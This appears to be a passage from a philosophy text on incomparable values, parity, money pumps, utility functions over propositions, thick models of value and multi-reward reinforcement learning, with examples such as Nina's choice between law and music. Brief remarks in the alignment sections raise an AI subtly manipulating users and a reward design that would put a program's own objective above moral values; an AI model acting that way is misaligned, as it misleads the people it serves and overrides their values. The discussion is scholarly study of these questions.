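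Chang accepts that none of the three usual relations holds between Nina's careers, but she thinks the careers are still comparable because there is a fourth relation, being on a par. Her main argument for it compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they worked in such different arts that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Chang imagines a line of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect can't make two things incomparable if they were comparable before. So Mozart is comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and the next, and eventually with Michelangelo.

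This resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, so it seems that we could remove the grains one at a time and still have a heap at the end. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's argument goes wrong in a similar way, by exploiting the vagueness of "is comparable with". *Parity and Comparability* (2016) objects that Chang's principle about small differences may assume what she wants to prove. Someone who believes in incomparability must still think either that it begins somewhere in the line or that it has no exact starting point.

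### Choosing what isn't worse

The name matters to Chang because she thinks people can rationally choose between options only if some relation, such as parity, holds between them. But a simpler rule, which Amartya Sen called maximisation, works whether or not such a relation holds. Under this rule, we may choose any option that isn't worse than another available one. If Nina can have law, law with the rise, or music, she shouldn't take the legal job without the rise, but she may take either of the others.

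Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges of numbers cannot represent parity, and gives a mathematical proof. Suppose we give each option a range, and call one option better only if its whole range is higher. Music gets 4 to 10 and law gets 5 to 9. The rise might move law to between 5.1 and 9.1, which still overlaps with music, as we wanted. But it also overlaps with the range for law without the rise, so we can't say that the better-paid job is better.

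It works better to use several scales at once. Suppose there are two reasonable ways for Nina to weigh money against music:

| Option | If money matters more | If music matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 4 |
| Law with the rise | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Music | 5 | 5 |

We can say that one option is better than another only if it has the higher number in both columns. Law with the rise is then better than law, and neither is better or worse than music. Nina still has to judge which ways of weighing are reasonable, but she doesn't have to pretend that only one is.

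Caspar Hare found a puzzle about options like these when they involve risk. Suppose Nina can't decide and is willing to let a coin decide for her. She can sign one of two contracts:

- The first gives her law with a £500 rise if the coin lands heads, and music with a £500 rise if it lands tails.
- The second gives her music if the coin lands heads, and law if it lands tails, with no rise either way.

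Both contracts give her an even chance of each career, and the first pays more, so it seems she should sign the first. But if the coin lands heads, the first contract gives her law with the rise and the second gives her music, and neither is better. The same is true if it lands tails. So the first contract looks better beforehand, even though its result won't be better whichever way the coin lands. Hare thinks she should sign the first. The table supports him if we add 0.1 to music for its rise, because the first contract then averages 5.6 in one column and 4.6 in the other, while the second averages 5.5 and 4.5.

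### Losing money one swap at a time

A person who can't rank some of her options seems open to exploitation. Suppose Nina has been offered the better-paid legal job. Music isn't worse, so she may swap that job for music. The ordinary legal job isn't worse than music, so she may swap again. Each swap was permissible, but she now has the job she started with at £500 a year less. If someone then offers to restore the £500 a year for a single payment of £100, she will pay. She then has her original offer but is £100 poorer, and the same swaps could be repeated.

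Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such arguments to defend the axioms of expected utility, including completeness, which Nina violates.

Nina's position is less dangerous than it looks, because she doesn't have to accept the swaps. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A wants to make every trade in the circle. Nina is only permitted to make the first two, so she can protect herself by never taking something worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the better-paid legal job for music, she will refuse the ordinary legal job.

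Gustafsson argues against relying on this kind of resolve. It does seem odd that a job offer Nina no longer has should affect what she does now. For careers there is a good answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Nien-hê Hsieh. A musical career is worth having only if she sticks to it, so the reasons for choosing it are also reasons against constantly switching. Chang thinks people can create reasons by committing to one of two options that are on a par. Broome thinks Nina may even take the worse legal job if she disowns her earlier decision. He finds her puzzling only if she endorses both decisions at the same time.

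Nina's rule doesn't show that she had a hidden ranking before she chose. If she refuses to leave music for law, perhaps she now prefers music and has a complete ranking. But she could equally well have kept the legal job at the start and refused to leave it for a slightly worse job in music.

Even if a money pump proved that Nina needs a complete ranking, it wouldn't prove that there is one for her to discover. A referee tosses a coin to decide who kicks off because one team has to, even though neither deserves it more than the other. Similarly, a person might have a practical reason to fill the gaps in her preferences even if there were matching gaps in how much things are worth.

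### A utility function over worlds

Even people with complete preferences may not have a utility function of the kind we usually imagine. Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, argues this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He accepts most of expected utility theory. His target is a view he calls reductive utility, which has three tenets:

1. The possible worlds that a rational agent has beliefs about are, more or less, possible physical configurations of the universe.
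2. A function that assigns a number to each of these worlds represents the agent's preferences.
3. The function is computable, which means that a computer program could work out its value for any world as accurately as we like.

Under the second tenet, if an agent cares about beauty, its utility function must be able to calculate how beautiful the world is from a complete list of where the particles are. The agent also can't know every physical fact about the world and still be unsure how good it is. If there are moral facts, the physical facts must determine them.

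Demski's objection to the third tenet uses a button. An agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. We can write each possible history as an endless row of digits, with a 0 for each day before the agent presses the button and a 1 for the day it does. A program can read along the row and print 10 when it reaches a 1. But however many zeros it has read, it can't print −10, because the agent may still press the button later. If every digit is 0, the program runs forever. So this simple preference has no computable utility function.

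Demski thinks such a preference may be legitimate, although a defender of reductive utility might be glad to exclude it because it can lead an agent to keep putting off pressing the button forever. He shows how an agent could have the preference without evaluating whole histories.

### Valuing propositions directly

The alternative comes from Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework, an agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to propositions, such as "it will rain" or "my daughter gets the job", without having to describe a whole world first. A world would be a proposition that left nothing out, and there may be no such proposition.

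The utilities must fit together. If X and Y can't both be true, then

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

where P is probability and U is utility. Suppose Maya has entered a draw. She has a probability of 0.2 of winning a trip to Iceland, which has a utility of 10 for her, and a probability of 0.3 of winning a week by the sea, which has a utility of 5. She then hears that she has won one of the two, but not which. The utility of this news is (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.5, which is 7. On the reductive view, we would get this number by averaging over all the worlds in which the news is true. Jeffrey and Bolker require only that Maya's utilities for the three propositions fit the formula.

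An agent with a button no longer has to search an endless row of digits. Suppose pressing the button is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. The agent starts with a probability of ½ that it will never press the button, ¼ that it will press it on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. The expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. If the first day passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to ⅓, and the expected utility falls to about −3.3. After a second day without a press, it is −6. As Demski points out, such an agent would press the button at once.

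Demski goes further and wants to combine this approach with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to claims that an agent hasn't had time to prove or refute. He admits that this doesn't prevent procrastination. If waiting had some real benefit, the agent might put off pressing the button for ever while always believing that it would eventually press it.

A critical review published beneath the post agrees that the first tenet causes a problem. If utility depends on particles, an agent has to rebuild its values whenever physicists decide that the world is made of something else, yet a mother can care about her children without knowing what they are made of. But the reviewer thinks Jeffrey and Bolker only hint at a solution, because they don't say what language the propositions are in or how an agent should revise its utilities as it learns. The reviewer also mentions a rival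 theory that deals with the problem and keeps utility functions.

On the third tenet, the reviewer doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions at all, and replies with another button example. Suppose someone writes a computer program at random by tossing coins, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can easily simulate this day by day. But the probability that the button ever gets pressed is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no computer can calculate to any accuracy we like. So the agent can't calculate its expected utility either, even though it values propositions rather than worlds.

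Demski later said that he had set up a false dichotomy to make three separate points: that beliefs needn't be about worlds, that utilities needn't be either, and that uncomputable utility functions seem less strange once we accept this. The reviewer's example counts mainly against the third. Maya can still value the news about her prize without valuing every world in which it is true.

All of this is about the preferences of a rational agent. A torturer's preferences could obey Jeffrey and Bolker's rules as well as a nurse's could. We need another premise to draw conclusions about moral worth, for example that the goodness of outcomes has the same structure as a rational agent's preferences. If that were true, a child's recovery might be good even if no number measured how good the whole world is.

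But the numbers in this framework also depend on what the agent believes. If Maya had thought Iceland more likely than the sea, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the same news would have had a utility of 8. A realist wouldn't want the worth of a child's recovery to depend on our beliefs, so she would have to say which probabilities are right. Demski's framework replaces a function over worlds, but it still gives every proposition a number on a single scale, so it doesn't help Nina.

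### Recording why people choose

Nina might get more help from thinking about her reasons. Some AI researchers have reached a similar view while working on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers in the field and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

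*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a utility function records what someone chose but not why. If two people put their careers before their relationships, one because she loves the work and the other because her parents insist, their rankings look the same. A ranking also can't easily show that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or looks after her health so she can be there for her children.

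Some economists and philosophers try to correct for the effects of ignorance or addiction on preferences, much as Railton did. Edelman and colleagues reply that we can't tell from preferences alone which choices are distorted.

One proposal is to use "thick models of value", a name that partly recalls thick concepts such as cruelty. These models record what a value is for, how it supports other values, and when people would regard one value as an improvement on another. If honesty and tact conflict, for instance, we might look for a broader value, such as respect for the listener, that explains when each should come first. Sensible people often settle such conflicts this way. A doctor who respects her patient tells him the diagnosis, but chooses a quiet room and doesn't read out the survival rates unless he asks.

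A method by Klingefjord and colleagues is one example of how this could work. A language model interviewed people about difficult requests, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". When they reflected on what they were paying attention to, they mentioned considerations such as whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. The researchers used these judgements to link the values in a graph, from which they picked out the values that participants considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

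That is impressive on such a divisive question, but people can think a process fair even when it reaches the wrong answer, as with elections. The interviewer may also have influenced what people said. Edelman and colleagues ask how we could reliably tell whether an AI system is giving someone moral help or subtly manipulating her. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

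Edelman and colleagues' approach also has to assume something about worth, because separating values from fads, slogans and addictions requires deciding what counts as a value. They accept this, and compare their models to a grammar, which limits how we form sentences but doesn't tell us what to say. The comparison is fair when they require only that people give reasons, but less convincing when they have to decide whether a community's change of values is an improvement, because people with different values will disagree.

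### One reward or several

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train AI systems. A program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns to get the largest total. Researchers who want the program to behave morally often add a moral reward. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), Knoks and Slavkovik ask what such numbers could mean.

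Knoks and Slavkovik suggest that we might read a positive reward as a reason for an action, or as a way in which the action is good. But one reward then gives us only one kind of reason, while ordinary choices involve several. Smoking a cigarette gives immediate pleasure but damages your health, while going for a run is uncomfortable but improves it. If we add these effects together, we lose track of the reasons for and against each choice. Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that reasons are just numbers that we can always add up.

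They therefore prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives each value its own reward, so we can read each reward as a separate moral reason. The design ranks the values by importance, and the program maximizes the most important one first, then the next, and so on. If safety ranks first and comfort second, a result of (5, 0) beats (4, 1000). No amount of comfort can make up for a loss of safety, and comfort only decides between results that are equally safe.

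Knoks and Slavkovik identify two limits of this design. The first is that the order of values never changes. If you can either save a drowning child or keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner, you should save the child. But helping children doesn't always come before keeping promises. If the child has only dropped a toy in the pond, and you have promised to drive your friend to hospital, the promise matters more. The second limit is that one of the supposedly moral values, "achievement", stands for the program's own objective. Knoks and Slavkovik think this value belongs to self-interest, and that when it ranks above a moral value, the program will sometimes put its own objective before morality. They don't claim that their method of assessing designs should be decisive.

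A designer could remove the fixed order by letting the importance of each reward depend on the situation. She would then have to specify what makes the promise matter more in the second case than in the first. If she used a formula that combined all the rewards into one total, she would have a single scale again, though she would know what had gone into it. Otherwise, the program would need another way to choose when the rewards conflict, such as Nina's rule of choosing an option that isn't worse than any other.

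### Rewriting a view as a function

A defender of utility functions can reply to all of these proposals that, whatever a moral view tells us to do, perhaps we can invent a function and describe the view as telling us to maximise it. Philosophers call this consequentialising. To do it, we take whatever the view treats as relevant to whether an act is right and count it as part of how good the outcome is.

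Promises are an easy example. Ann has promised to help Bob move house on Saturday, which would produce 10 units of welfare. She could spend the day at a food bank instead and produce 12. On a view that takes promises seriously, she should help Bob unless she could do far more good elsewhere. We can consequentialise this view by counting a broken promise as bad in itself, worth −5. Going to the food bank then scores 12 − 5 = 7, and helping Bob scores 10. If Ann could instead save a child and produce 100, breaking her promise would score 95, and she should break it. The function gives the same verdict as the view in both cases.

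The function stops matching many people's views about promises if Ann can prevent two strangers from breaking similar promises by breaking her own. Other things being equal, her broken promise would subtract 5 and theirs would subtract 10 in total, so the function favors breaking hers. Many people who take promises seriously think she should keep her word anyway. We can repair the function by making Ann's own broken promises count for −20. But when one of the strangers decides what to do, *his* promises have to count for more. We then have a different function for each person instead of a single measure of how good each outcome is.

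Douglas Portmore and others accept this, and rank outcomes from the point of view of whoever is choosing. Campbell Brown thinks it gives up too much. In *Consequentialize This* (2011), he defined consequentialism so that everyone has to use the same ranking, and proved that some moral views can't then be rewritten. He divided consequentialism into three conditions, and a view that breaks any of them resists the treatment:

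- Agent neutrality: the view doesn't set different aims for different people. The view about promises breaks this condition.
- No moral dilemmas: people always have at least one permissible option. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. Someone may think that whatever she does is wrong. No function can agree, because one of her options must have the highest number, or several must tie for it.
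- Dominance: a more technical condition on how the view's verdicts about different choices fit together.

Nina's careers show that incomparability can't be rewritten as a utility function either. If she may choose either law or music, the function must give them the same number. If she may choose either music or law with the rise, these must have the same number too. Then law has the same number with or without the rise, but she ought to prefer law with the rise. So no function that assigns one number to each career can match all three verdicts.

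A consequentialiser can avoid this by describing the outcomes in more detail. She can say that taking the ordinary legal job *after refusing the rise* is a different outcome from taking it when nobody offered a rise, and give it a lower number. This works, but the same method would let her fit a function to almost any pattern of choices. If a man always took the second-largest slice of cake, she could say that he was maximising a function in which taking the largest slice on offer is a bad outcome. She would have described his habit accurately without explaining whether he was being polite or watching his weight.

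The same is true of Ann's promise. We chose −5 to fit verdicts we had already reached, so it can't justify them. The extra badness that some utilitarians give to killing in Transplant has the same problem. If Bob asks Ann why she came, she can say that she gave him her word and that he turned down other help because of it. Saying that a world with a broken promise has five fewer units of value would add nothing to those reasons.

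Portmore thinks a consequentialist version can do more than this. He finds it hard to believe that it could be wrong to bring about the best available outcome, and a consequentialist version explains why it never is. This is a good reason to look for one, but the explanation works only if we can tell which outcome is best before we know what Ann ought to do. We can usually do that with pain and hunger. We know that it is bad for Bob to hurt his back, whoever is responsible and whatever anyone has promised. It is much harder with Ann's promise, because a stranger who cared equally about everyone would have no reason to count her broken promise as worse than anyone else's. To do so, he would have to know that Ann is the one choosing and that people should keep their own promises even when breaking them would prevent other promises from being broken, and then he would already know what she should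 do.
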